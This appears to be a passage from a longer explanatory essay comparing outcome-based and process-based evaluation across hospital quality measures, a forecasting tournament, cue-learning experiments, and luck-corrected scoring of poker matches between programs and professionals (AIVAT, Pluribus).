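*Assessing the quality of care* (Davies and Crombie, 1995), an editorial in the same issue of the BMJ, adds that much of health care lacks this kind of evidence. Where the evidence exists, Davies and Crombie think an audit has the further advantage of showing what to fix, which a high death rate does not do. If only 30% of eligible patients receive clot-dissolving drugs within six hours, the hospital should give them to more patients, sooner.

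Evidence about a treatment can also go out of date. Beta-blockers were on the 1995 list, but much of the research behind them came before hospitals routinely reopened blocked arteries or prescribed statins, as trial leader Borja Ibáñez notes in the American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blocker Therapy Following MI the Focus of Late-Breaking Research at ESC Congress* (2025). *Beta-Blockers after Myocardial Infarction with Normal Ejection Fraction* (2025) pooled five randomized trials with 17,801 patients whose hearts still pumped normally after a heart attack. According to the Goodfellow Unit's *Beta-blockers not effective after MI when ejection fraction is preserved*, 8.1% of those assigned to beta-blockers died, had another heart attack or developed heart failure over a median of 3.6 years, compared with 8.3% of the rest, a difference that chance could easily produce.

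These trials don't cover patients whose hearts pump poorly. But an audit that still required hospitals to prescribe beta-blockers to every heart-attack patient at discharge would mark hospitals down for omitting a drug that makes no apparent difference to many of those patients. That error is a bias, so a larger sample would not correct it.

A list of treatments also leaves out some aspects of care. Mant and Hicks consider this the more serious problem with their analysis, and give as examples the skill of the cardiac arrest team and the staff's ability to handle complications. If such skills greatly affect survival, the death rate becomes more useful, because it reflects their effect. In *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care* (2001), Mant argues that improving outcome measures is worth the effort only where differences in care are likely to change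 outcomes substantially and the outcome is common enough to give the comparison statistical power.

### Differences between patients

Real hospitals have different mixes of patients. Statisticians try to correct for this with *risk adjustment*, which compares each hospital's deaths with the number expected given its patients' ages, illnesses and other characteristics. Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007), in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, think people trust it too much. Statisticians cannot adjust for characteristics that were not recorded. Adjustment can even make a comparison less fair if a risk factor is more dangerous for some groups than for others. For example, if age raises the risk of death more steeply among poor patients, a formula that uses the average effect of age will predict too few deaths at hospitals in poor areas, and those hospitals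 will look worse than they are.

Lilford and colleagues cite modelling in which more than half of the hospitals with the worst care had death rates in the normal range. They particularly oppose using death rates to punish or reward hospitals, because managers who distrust a figure tend to look for ways to improve it without improving care. Some hospitals have moved patients into more severe diagnostic categories or chosen patients with better prospects.

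Differences between patients can also bias process measures. A very sick patient needs more care, so there are more chances to leave something out. Lilford and colleagues recommend dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities for error instead of by the number of patients, which removes part of this bias. Death rates can't be corrected this way, because each patient can die only once. Lilford and colleagues also concede that audits are expensive, since someone with clinical training has to read the case notes, and that hospitals may neglect whatever the audit leaves out.

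How much do chance and patient mix affect each type of measure in practice? Abel, Saunders and colleagues (2017), in *Variation and statistical reliability of publicly reported primary care diagnostic activity indicators*, examined 2013 cancer figures for more than 7,600 English general practices. They calculated each measure's *reliability*, the share of the variation that is more than chance:

reliability = B / (B + W/n),

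where B is the variance of the true differences between practices, W is the variance due to chance for a single patient or event, and n is the number of these that the practice has. Reliability rises towards 1 as n grows. A common minimum for a quality measure is 0.7.

The rate at which practices urgently referred patients for suspected cancer had a median reliability of 0.97, and half the practices could reach 0.7 with about a tenth of a year of data. The share of cancers discovered only through an emergency admission had a reliability of 0.24. Half the practices would need more than 7.6 years of data to reach 0.7 on this measure, because the median practice has only 28 new cancer patients a year.

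A measure's reliability depends more on the number of cases than on whether it measures process or outcomes. Urgent referrals for suspected lung cancer are a process measure, but the median practice makes only five a year, and their reliability was 0.60. Once chance was removed, patients' age and sex accounted for about three quarters of the remaining variation between practices in bowel-cancer screening.

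High reliability means only that practices really differ, not necessarily in quality. Abel and colleagues call their figures "activity" indicators because nobody knows what level of referral is best. In an accompanying editorial, Tinmouth notes that only a few of the process indicators have been shown to be linked to outcomes such as survival. Most of them have the precision of a process measure but lack the evidence that the 1995 standard requires.

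### Whether better process goes with fewer deaths

If the audited steps matter, hospitals that perform them more often should have lower death rates, other things being equal. Two large American studies from 2006 tested this for heart disease, and their results seem at first to conflict.

*Association between hospital process performance and outcomes* (Peterson, Roe and colleagues, 2006) covered 64,775 patients at 350 hospitals, all with a heart attack or threatened heart attack of a type that does not fully block an artery. The study measured how often hospitals gave nine recommended treatments to patients who were due them. The quarter of hospitals with the lowest adherence gave 63% of the treatments due, and 6.31% of their patients died in hospital. In the top quarter, these figures were 82% and 4.15%. After adjustment for patients' risk, each 10% rise in adherence went with 10% lower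 odds of death. At that rate, moving from 63% to 82% would lower mortality from 6.31% to about 5.2%, half of the raw gap. Even some of this smaller reduction may be due to other things that good hospitals do well.

*Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction* (2006) compared 962 hospitals on the heart-attack process measures that the US government collects. Some of the measures were clearly related to deaths within 30 days, but together they explained only 6.0% of the variation in risk-adjusted death rates between hospitals.

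Both findings can be true. A treatment can save lives while accounting for little of the difference between hospitals, especially if most hospitals already give it to most patients. The 6% figure is therefore poor evidence that the treatments don't work, though it is better evidence that a hospital's process score can't substitute for its death rate. The other 94% may reflect unmeasured skill, unrecorded differences between patients, or chance, and the figure alone can't show how much each contributes.

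More recent research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is less favourable to process measures. Since 2015, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs public health insurance for older Americans, has required hospitals to report whether they complete a set of steps called SEP-1. The steps include blood cultures, antibiotics within three hours, repeated blood tests and, for some patients, a large volume of fluid. Missing any required step counts as failing the whole set.

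For *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025) read the records of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals. Among patients who received every step, 11.9% died in hospital, compared with 16.1% of the others. The table shows how the odds of death for patients who received every step, relative to the others, changed as the researchers adjusted for more differences between the groups.

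| Adjusted for | Odds of death relative to patients with incomplete care |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 |
| Age, other illnesses and similar background | 0.71 |
| Source of infection as well | 0.71 |
| Severity of illness as well | 0.86 |
| How complicated the case was as well | 1.08 |

The apparent benefit came largely from differences between the patients whose care passed the test and those whose care failed it. People in septic shock need more steps, so their care has more chances to fail, and they are also more likely to die. Confused patients and those without a fever take longer to diagnose. Lilford and colleagues hoped to reduce this bias by counting errors per opportunity, but an all-or-nothing score increases it.

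The study is too small to settle whether the steps help. The final figure has a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.91. For patients in septic shock, the estimate stayed near 0.5 throughout but was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Only 16.5% of the failures came from late antibiotics, although earlier research suggests that giving antibiotics promptly is the step that matters most. The study also compares patients, not hospitals. Rhee and colleagues summarize studies of the whole system, which found that hospitals gave more antibiotics and fluids after SEP-1 began but that sepsis deaths did not fall as a result. CIDRAP's *Study finds no link between CMS sepsis bundle, fewer deaths* describes a review of 17 studies that also found no good evidence of a survival benefit, though none of the studies was at low risk of bias.

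A Swedish study of heart-valve replacements, *Association between quality of care indicators and clinical outcomes*, looks far more encouraging, since 16 of its 20 measurable quality indicators were associated with better survival after one year. But several of the strongest indicators were early results of the operation, such as no stroke, no new kidney dialysis or no blocked coronary artery, and patients who avoid these complications would be expected to live longer.

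Professional societies have urged CMS to judge sepsis care by risk-adjusted outcomes instead, and American policy has been moving toward outcome measures for other conditions. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) summarizes rules issued in July 2026. The rules drop two measures of whether hospitals take steps to prevent blood clots and one of whether patients go home with clot-preventing drugs, and they add a measure that counts clots after surgery. The rate of death within 30 days of a heart attack remains a measure, but CMS will calculate it from two years of data instead of three.

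Using two years of data instead of three makes chance more important, but CMS will also start counting patients in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now cover more than half of the people in Medicare. If these patients have heart attacks at about the same rate as other Medicare patients, the two years will include at least a third more patients than the three years did, and the margin of error of a typical hospital's death rate will shrink by about 13%. But a hospital with few Medicare Advantage patients will have up to a third fewer cases than before, so its death rate will be less certain.

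## Forecasters held to their results or to their reasoning

Death rates and treatment audits help outsiders compare hospitals, but feedback should also help the people who receive it improve. Psychologists have tested whether this happens more under *outcome accountability*, where people must answer for their results, or *process accountability*, where they must answer for how they reached their decisions. Most of the early experiments were single laboratory sessions, and many researchers came to favor process accountability, but results from a ten-month forecasting tournament favored outcome accountability.

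### The forecasting tournament

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment run in the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean test of a long-range missile. They could revise a forecast until the question was settled. All first took a 90-minute course that taught them, among other things, to check how often similar events had happened.

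The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to three groups of just over 600 each. Members of the outcome group received a ranking, along with accuracy scores about three times a month as questions were settled. Members of the process group received a monthly score for their methods, and members of the hybrid group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

Half of the process score measured how often people updated their forecasts, how many links they put in their written reasons, how many news stories they opened, and how many substantial comments they wrote. In the three previous years, these habits had been associated with accuracy. The other half came from about 11 trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful each written explanation was. The process group also learned how every question turned out, but got their accuracy scores only after the season ended.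 The experiment therefore varied people's accountability more than the information they received.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each possible answer and the outcome (1 if that answer was correct, 0 if not). Someone who gives 75% to an event that then happens scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and always saying 50% scores 0.5. They averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the average on 135 questions. They also recorded how often a written explanation led a reader to change a forecast.

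| Group | Brier score of the group's average forecast (lower is better) | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between the outcome and process groups. For individual forecasters the gap was only 0.018, which was barely significant, and the hybrid group did as well as the outcome group. The gap between the averaged forecasts could be larger because people in the process group tended to make the same mistakes, and averaging cancels only errors that differ. The two analyses also weight the forecasts differently, which may explain some of the difference.

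Chang and colleagues asked whether process accountability might help at first and outcome accountability later. Individuals in the two groups were almost equally accurate on the earliest questions, but by the end of the season those in the process group were less accurate by about 0.04, assuming the statistical model measures the season on a scale from 0 to 1.

A separate group was not held accountable and received no feedback. Its average forecast scored 0.411, compared with 0.282 for an outcome-accountable group. This fits earlier findings, noted in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), that accountability sometimes makes people's probabilities more realistic. But Chang and colleagues caution that they did not assign people to the no-accountability group at random. That group also had no training, but this probably matters little, because outcome-accountable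 forecasters scored about the same without training (0.269) as with it.

### How many questions it takes

A forecaster's score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. Suppose an event has a true probability of 75%, and one forecaster says 75% while another says 60%. If the event happens, they score 0.125 and 0.32, where lower is better. If it doesn't, they score 1.125 and 0.72, so the worse forecaster gets the better score one time in four.

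For a true probability *p* and a forecast *q*, the expected Brier score is

2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p).

The first term is the forecaster's own error, and the second is uncertainty that nobody could avoid. The expected scores are 0.375 and 0.42, a difference in skill of 0.045. On any one question, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.26, almost six times the difference in skill. By the same calculation as for the three-step task, a 95% confidence interval centered on the true difference excludes zero after about 130 unrelated questions of this kind, close to the number in the tournament.

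The tournament could detect the gap between its groups with fewer questions. The published test result implies that the difference between the process and outcome groups' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.17 per question, so around 40 questions would have been enough to detect a gap of 0.053. Both groups answered the same questions, which helped because a surprising event hurts everyone's score, and subtracting one group's score from the other's removes much of that shared luck. If the groups had answered different questions, detecting the same gap would have required about 150.

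Adding forecasters can't make up for having too few questions. If North Korea unexpectedly tests a missile, everyone who gave it a low probability scores badly on that question, however many forecasters there are. The same chance events may also affect several questions about one crisis, so 135 questions may give less information than the calculation implies.

Past scores contain useful information about skill. Atanasov (2020) cites earlier research in which giving more weight to forecasters with better records made the pooled forecast more accurate.

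### Why better process scores did not bring better forecasts

In all three groups, people who reported using the course's guidelines more often were more accurate. Yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them did worst. The guidelines and the rewarded habits may partly have been signs of a good forecaster rather than causes of good forecasts. Someone who follows world affairs closely will open many news stories, but paying people to open news stories may not give them that person's understanding.

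Another possible explanation is that the process group stuck too closely to the guidelines. In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) distinguish between following the rules too closely and straying too far from them, two errors people make when conditions keep changing. Chang and colleagues suggest that pure process accountability can make people feel too safe and give them little reason to look beyond the rules.

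Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Readers changed their forecasts 29% more often after reading an explanation from the process group than after one from the outcome group. Across all groups, 85% of these changes were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same for every group's explanations. The process group's explanations were therefore more persuasive but no more accurate, and readers gained more from them overall because they acted on them more often. The hybrid group was nearly as persuasive and lost no individual accuracy, so a mixed score looks attractive for an organization that needs its analysts to teach each other.

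### Predicting from unreliable cues

Laboratory research had given outcome feedback a poor reputation. In a typical experiment, a person predicts a number from several *cues* (pieces of information that are each only loosely related to it), sees the right answer, and moves on to the next case. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on this kind of learning.

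In a 1965 experiment by Todd and Hammond, 72 students looked at cards showing a circle with a line across it and a pointer on its edge, and estimated the number on the back. Some students saw the number after each estimate. Others learned how strongly each cue was related to the number and how heavily they had been relying on it. Students who got this second kind of feedback did better, and also seeing the right answers did not help them further.

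Hammond, Summers and Deane (1973) gave 30 students the right answer after every trial (outcome feedback), information about how the task worked, or both. According to Holzworth's summary, the students didn't need outcome feedback to improve, and it impeded their performance.

Seeing the right answers can make people's predictions worse, because each answer is partly luck and people try to learn from the luck too. Suppose someone already knows the best way to combine the cues, but shifts each prediction by half of the luck in the previous answer. The shift adds a quarter (½²) of the luck's variance to the unavoidable error, so their average squared error rises by 25%. Kuylenstierna and Brehmer saw something similar in 1981, when high-school students tried complicated rules to account for random fluctuations, although a straight line would have predicted best.

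Rewarding people for accuracy can make them less accurate. *Learning From Feedback* (Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues, 1991) describes an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people received a rule that would have let them choose correctly 70% of the time. Those with incentives for accuracy were more willing to abandon the rule, and did worse as a result.

People can therefore know the right weights for the cues and still apply them inconsistently. An equation from 1964, which Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, used to analyze 259 such tasks, separates the two problems. In its simplest form,

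achievement = predictability × knowledge × consistency.

Achievement is the correlation between a person's predictions and the right answers. Predictability is the highest correlation that the cues allow. Knowledge is how well the weights a person gives the cues match the best ones, and consistency is how closely the predictions follow the person's own weights.

Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues and only outcome feedback. The highest possible correlation was 0.83, and people reached about 0.73. Their consistency was about 0.90, and their knowledge, estimated from the other published figures, was about 0.94. With these values, the equation gives an achievement of 0.71, close to the actual figure. People learned from results alone most of what there was to learn, though inconsistency limited their achievement slightly more than imperfect knowledge did.

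But the cues in that task had straight-line relationships with the answer. When Hoffman, Earle and Slovic used curved relationships in 1981, people learned the task from computer displays that showed how it worked and how they themselves were responding, but not from being told the right answers.

Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor reviewed this research in 1989 and divided the extra feedback into information about the task, the person's own judgments, and how the two were related. Such feedback improved performance overall because of the information about the task. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues then tested these three kinds of information in an experiment, reported in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*. *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration* (1994) repeated the work and confirmed that people needed task information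 to improve.

The same approach has worked in medical teaching. In a 1986 study by Wigton, Patil and Hoellerich, a computer compared the weight some students gave each clinical finding with the correct weight. These students learned to diagnose urinary infections more accurately than students who found out only whether their diagnoses were right.

Extra feedback doesn't always help. *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* reports an experiment in which 972 people used two-valued cues to predict which of two events would happen. No type of added feedback improved their performance over 300 trials, and every type except the percentage of correct answers made it worse.

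### Blaming failure on chance

To learn from results, people must also judge how much of a result was their own doing. Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Blaming luck, claiming skill*, studied this with a touchscreen game in which players had less than a second to hit a cartoon mole. In some periods, players succeeded if they hit close enough to the mole's center, and in others, success was random. Periods averaged about 29 hits and changed without notice. After each of 560 hits, players saw whether they had succeeded and then said whether skill or chance was currently deciding the results.

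The 66 players answered correctly 65% of the time on average. Okamoto and colleagues excluded 15 from further analysis, mostly for performing near chance or giving almost the same answer throughout. The other 51 chose "skill" more often after a success than after a failure. A small difference would be reasonable, since players succeeded 56% of the time in the skill periods and 50% in the random ones. But simulated players who judged their hits correctly and treated successes and failures alike did not show this bias.

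The researchers explained the players' answers with a model. After each hit, the simulated player judges whether it was close enough to deserve success. If the result doesn't match that judgment, the player counts the mismatch as evidence that the game is random. This evidence adds up from hit to hit, but older evidence gradually counts for less.

To match the real answers, the model had to assume that players believed the successful zone extended almost twice as far from the center as it really did. A player who believes this expects a poor hit to succeed and blames chance when it fails. The model also had to include a general tendency to answer "skill" after successes. The mistaken boundary mattered more, because using the true one worsened the model's fit more than treating successes and failures alike in either of the two ways tested. Okamoto and colleagues interpret the mistaken boundary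 as a sign that players overestimated their own ability, but concede that players may instead have thought the game was easier than it was.

The bias also affected players' next answers. Players who had just blamed chance were more likely to blame it again after a failure than after a success, while those who had just credited skill were more likely to credit it again after a success. The effect on their play is less clear. They hit closer to the center after a failure whichever explanation they chose, and the experiment found no evidence that they adjusted their aim strategically. It is therefore good evidence that people misjudge luck, but weak evidence that this stops them from improving.

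People who judged surgeons by their results gave luck too little weight, but these players gave it too much when it excused their own failures. This error is a bias, so more attempts would not correct it. A tournament offers some protection because a bad score still counts toward a forecaster's average, even if the forecaster blames it on luck.

### When results are the better teacher

Outcome feedback did well in the tournament and poorly in some of the laboratory studies, and a likely reason is the quality of the process standard. In the laboratory, the researchers had written the rule connecting the cues to the answer, so their information about the task was correct by design. Nobody has such a rule for wars and epidemics, so Chang and colleagues had to build their standard from past experience. They acknowledge that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process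 group. The number of trials can't explain the difference, because laboratory participants often had 200 or more, compared with the tournament's 135 questions.

A rough calculation shows how noise, the number of trials and the quality of the standard trade off. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much better one method is than another. Trying both on *n* questions gives an estimate with an expected squared error of σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the difference on one question. A process standard avoids this noise, but if it misstates the difference by an amount *b*, its squared error stays at b² however many questions there are. Results are the better guide once

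n > (σ/b)².

With the tournament's σ of about 0.17, it takes about 12 questions for results to become a more accurate measure than a standard that is wrong by 0.05, and about 73 if the standard is wrong by 0.02. Results never become more accurate than a perfect standard. Wei and colleagues found the same tradeoff between noise and bias in training with a critic.

The calculation assumes that people average their results sensibly, which many laboratory participants failed to do. Tournament organizers calculated the forecasters' average scores for them, and the forecasters had months to reconsider their methods and faced only moderate uncertainty. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Philip Tetlock, found that accountability generally did not improve judgments on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes made them worse.

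Harsh scoring can interfere with learning too. In experiments by Hogarth and colleagues, people received 500 points minus a penalty proportional to their squared error, so an error of 50 scored 475 under a lenient penalty and −750 under a severe one. People learned best under intermediate penalties. The researchers argue that lenient scores barely distinguish good decisions from bad ones, while severe scores lead people to keep changing strategies.

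People can also learn things from results that nobody thought to include in the standard. In experiments Klayman published in 1988, 36 students learned to predict a computer display whose behavior depended partly on cues nobody had pointed out to them. They discovered these cues from outcome feedback, and did so more effectively when they could design their own tests.

A correct standard can go out of date, as the advice on beta-blockers did. In another experiment in Holzworth's bibliography, 29 nurses learned from right answers to give three cues weights of two thirds, one third and zero. After 100 trials, the researchers reversed the weights, so that the most useful cue became worthless. The nurses did not rank the cues correctly again until the third block of 20 trials. Anyone judging them by a process standard based on the original weights would have counted each of their corrections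 as a mistake.

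## Poker matches with the luck of the cards removed

Besides judging decisions by their results or by their steps, we can judge them by their results after subtracting an estimate of the luck involved. This requires knowing which chance events were possible at each point and how likely each one was. Doctors and forecasters rarely know that, but in a card game everyone knows what is in the deck. Researchers who build poker programs have worked out the method in detail because they want to know whether a program plays better than a person, and they can't ask people to play a million hands.

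### Eighty thousand hands without a clear winner

In April and May 2015, a program called Claudico played four leading specialists in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em at a casino in Pittsburgh. In this game, each player gets two private cards, up to five shared cards appear in stages, and the players can bet up to all their chips before and after each stage. Ganzfried (2015), one of the program's three creators, describes the match in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*.

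The professionals won 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands, or about 9 chips per hand. Researchers usually express such margins in thousandths of a *big blind* (mbb), the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. The big blind was 100 chips, so the margin was 92 mbb per hand. Ganzfried considers this fairly decisive, but it was statistically significant only at the 90% level, not the usual 95%. If the test was two-sided, the margin had a standard error of about 50 mbb per hand even after 80,000 hands.

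The organizers had already tried to reduce the luck. Each professional had a partner in another room who played the same deals with the program's cards, while the program played the professional's. In Ganzfried's example, one professional holds a pair of aces against the program's kings and wins $5,000, which looks like good play. The partner holds the kings against the program's aces and loses $10,000. Over the two hands the program is $5,000 ahead, so it probably played this deal better.

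Playing every deal twice cancels much of the advantage of better cards, but Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, calls the improvement modest. The method also yields only one measurement for every two hands. Good players vary their play at random so that opponents can't predict their moves, which adds luck that replaying the deal doesn't remove.

### A correction for one card

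The alternative is to correct each hand separately. Suppose chance is about to deal one card, and card *c* comes with probability p(c). Someone has written down an estimate u(c) of how much the player can expect to win after each possible card. If card *d* comes and the hand ends with result R, then

adjusted result = R + Σ p(c)u(c) − u(d).

The formula adds the average estimated value over all possible cards and subtracts the estimated value of the card that was dealt. Together, these two steps subtract the estimated luck term in the skill and luck identity, so a player loses some credit after a good card and gains some after a bad one.

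The correction averages zero even if the estimate u is inaccurate, as long as the probabilities are right and nobody chose u after seeing which card came. Over many deals, each card *c* comes a fraction p(c) of the time, so the average of u(d) is Σ p(c)u(c), which is the amount the formula adds.

For example, suppose one card from a full deck decides a hand, and the player wins 40 chips if it is a heart and loses 20 otherwise. The true value of the hand is 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 20 = −5 chips. An evaluator roughly estimates the value as +30 after a heart and −10 after any other suit. These estimates average 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 10 = 0. If a heart comes, the adjusted result is 40 + 0 − 30 = 10, and otherwise it is −20 + 0 + 10 = −10.

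| Value estimate (heart / other suit) | Adjusted result after a heart | Adjusted result after another suit | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40 | −20 | −5 | 26.0 |
| Rough (30 / −10) | 10 | −10 | −5 | 8.7 |
| Perfect (40 / −20) | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Backwards (−20 / 40) | 85 | −35 | −5 | 52.0 |

The average is right in every row, even when the evaluator has the values backwards, and only the spread changes. The rough estimate cuts the standard deviation to a third, so the evaluator needs only a ninth as many hands for the same precision. The backwards estimate quadruples the number of hands needed.

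A bad estimate reduces precision but does not introduce bias, because the whole result stays in the formula and the estimate enters twice with opposite signs. A critic's errors do cause bias, because its estimates partly replace the later results.

Statisticians call this kind of correction a *control variate*. If a quantity w has a known average ω and tends to rise and fall with the result, they subtract c(w − ω) from the result, where c is a constant. The best choice of c leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original variance, where ρ is the correlation between w and the result, so a correlation of 0.95 removes about 90% of the variance. The poker correction sets c to 1, which works well if the estimates are on roughly the right scale.

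### The program's own choices and its hidden cards

In a 2009 method called MIVAT, White and Bowling applied this correction to every card dealt in a hand. An earlier version, DIVAT, needed a complete strategy for every player to estimate values, but MIVAT can use any value estimates. MIVAT still leaves most of the noise, including noise from the players' own random choices.

In *AIVAT*, Neil Burch and three colleagues also removed the luck in the random choices of any player whose strategy is known. If a program's strategy is to bluff one time in ten with a certain hand, its decision is like a draw from a deck of ten cards, one of which is marked "bluff", so the same formula applies. The evaluator adds the probability-weighted average of the estimated values of all the actions the program might have taken, and subtracts the estimated value of the action it took. The skill and luck identity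 would count a gain from such a draw as skill. AIVAT removes it because the purpose is to rate the strategy, and the draw could have gone the other way.

AIVAT also uses the fact that opponents can't see the program's private cards, so they would have acted the same way whatever it held, as long as its visible actions were the same. Suppose the program calls a final bet and loses 100 chips, but it would have played identically with three other hands, each equally likely and each strong enough to win 100 chips. AIVAT replaces the loss of 100 with the average over the four hands, a gain of 50. When the hands are not equally likely, it weights each one by the chance that the program would hold it and play it that way. This averaging comes from an earlier method called *imaginary observations*, and AIVAT applies it within each correction as well as to the final result.

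AIVAT needs the program's probability of taking each action with each hand. The program's developers can supply these probabilities, but a human opponent can't supply their own, so AIVAT makes no correction for the opponent's decisions.

Burch and his colleagues tested the methods on a million hands of no-limit hold'em with a big blind of 2 chips. A weak program played against itself, so its true average winnings were zero.

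| Method | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Hands needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won, no correction | 26.0 | 100% |
| MIVAT (cards only) | 21.3 | 67% |
| MIVAT with imaginary observations | 16.1 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.1 | 10% |

AIVAT cut the standard deviation to about a third, so a match needs only about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. The gain was nearly the same against a much stronger opponent, although the value estimates came from a simplified game that grouped most card situations together. If AIVAT had reduced the noise in the Claudico match this much, a margin of 92 mbb would have been more than five standard errors from zero. The reduction would probably have been smaller, because the duplicate deals had already removed some of the luck.

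AIVAT reduces the standard deviation more when its estimates are more accurate. In Leduc hold'em, a toy game with one private card per player and one shared card, Burch's team could calculate almost perfect values for a program playing against itself, and AIVAT removed 99.8% of the standard deviation. When the opponent called and raised at random, the same estimates no longer fitted the game well, and the reduction fell to 75%.

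Unbiasedness also prevents players from raising their expected adjusted score by changing their play to suit the value estimate. In contrast, models in training can learn to exploit an imperfect step scorer.

### Losing players who were ahead, and a winning program that was behind

*DeepStack* (2017) describes a match between the program of that name and 33 professionals from 17 countries. They played 44,852 hands in total, and 11 of the professionals completed the 3,000 hands the organizers requested. Schmid, who worked on the program, gives its average winnings as 492 ± 220 mbb per hand before adjusting for the luck of the cards and 486 ± 40 after, with 95% confidence intervals. Without the adjustment, an interval as narrow as the second would have taken about 30 times as many hands.

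The difference matters more for individual players. Cloud and Laber list the average number of chips that each professional won or lost, in records that include a few extra hands. Before adjustment, three of the 11 who completed the match finished ahead of the program. Dmitry Lesnoy won about 12 chips, or 115 mbb, per hand, but Schmid gives him an adjusted loss of 411 ± 138 mbb. Martin Sturc won about 500 mbb per hand, but his adjusted result was a loss of 70 ± 119 mbb, the only one of the 11 that was not statistically significant. Judging by the variance of his results, his unadjusted figure had a margin of error of nearly 600 mbb, so the gap between his two scores is not especially surprising.

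The program had bad luck in a later match. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, tested Pluribus, a program for the six-player game, against professionals who had each won at least $1 million. Five professionals from a pool of 13 played against it each day, for a total of 10,000 hands over 12 days. Pluribus lost chips, averaging −70 mbb per hand with a standard error of 88, as Kim and Sandholm (2026) report in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*.

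After adjustment with a six-player version of AIVAT, Pluribus was ahead by 47.7 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25.0. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, checking only whether the program was better than break-even, and got a *p*-value of 0.028. A two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97 mbb, so this match alone is only moderate evidence that Pluribus was the better player. In a second experiment, professionals each played alone against five copies of the program, and Pluribus won by 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15.

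The correction turned a loss into a win, a change of 118 mbb that bad luck could plausibly explain. If the luck that AIVAT removed was unrelated to the noise that remained, it had a standard error of roughly 84 mbb, so bad luck at least this large would occur in about one match in twelve. Without the adjustment, the professionals would have had to play about 124,000 hands to get a standard error of 25 mbb.

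Brown and Sandholm could not apply the same correction to the human players, because nobody knew the probabilities behind the professionals' choices and most of the hands they played barely involved Pluribus. After a simpler correction for starting cards, the participant who played the most hands (9,121) had a result of +142 mbb, with a standard error of 86. The researchers concluded that the data could not support any meaningful claim about an individual player.

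They nevertheless based the professionals' pay on adjusted scores. Each player earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand, with half a cent more for each additional mbb in their adjusted win rate. The players did not learn their adjusted rates until the experiment ended. The adjustment reduced the cards' effect on the reward for good play, but over a few thousand hands much of the pay still depended on luck.

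### Choosing the value estimate after the match

The guarantee of zero bias holds for any value estimate, but Kim and Sandholm showed that choosing the estimate after seeing the hands can do harm.

The heart game shows the problem. Suppose that 100 hands produce 30 hearts instead of the expected 25. The average correction over those hands is then

0.05 × [u(other suit) − u(heart)].

If u is set before the deals, nobody knows whether hearts will come too often or too rarely, so the correction averages zero. Someone who sets u afterwards can make the player look good by choosing 0 for u(heart) and 1,000 for u(other suit), which adds 50 chips per hand to the average. In this simple game, the trick is easy to spot because the adjusted results jump between 790 and −270. But no-limit poker has so many possible situations that most of those in a match occur only once. If the estimate has a separate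 adjustable number for each situation, someone can choose those numbers to shift the average and remove the scatter at the same time.

Kim and Sandholm tried this on the 10,000 published hands from the Pluribus match. They corrected only for the cards because they did not have the program's action probabilities. They assigned a number to each situation and had a computer tune those numbers to make each player's corrected results vary as little as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win between 2,006 and 2,064 mbb per hand, with standard errors of 25 to 113. Poker players regard even 100 mbb per hand as an immense win rate. The result is also impossible, since one player's winnings are another's losses and they cannot all win.

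Next, they tuned the estimates to reach a chosen verdict. For every player, they produced one set of estimates that made the player a clear winner and another that made the same player a clear loser, all with *p*-values below 10⁻⁶⁰. Anyone who saw only one of these analyses would find overwhelming evidence for its verdict, from a method with a valid proof that it is unbiased.

The remedy is to choose the value estimate before seeing the data. Kim and Sandholm know of no published match that broke this rule, and they state that the original Pluribus result was correct. But earlier papers had said little about how to choose the estimate. White and Bowling had recommended fitting it to minimize the variance in a sample of hands, which is safe only if the evaluator then applies the estimate to different hands.

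### Giving uncertain hands less weight

Kim and Sandholm also looked for a legitimate way to get more information from a match. A value estimate learned from past hands will be more reliable in familiar situations than in rare ones. They calculated how much variance the estimate adds to each hand's adjusted result, then weighted each hand by one divided by that variance. If the results are independent, this weighting gives the average with the smallest possible variance.

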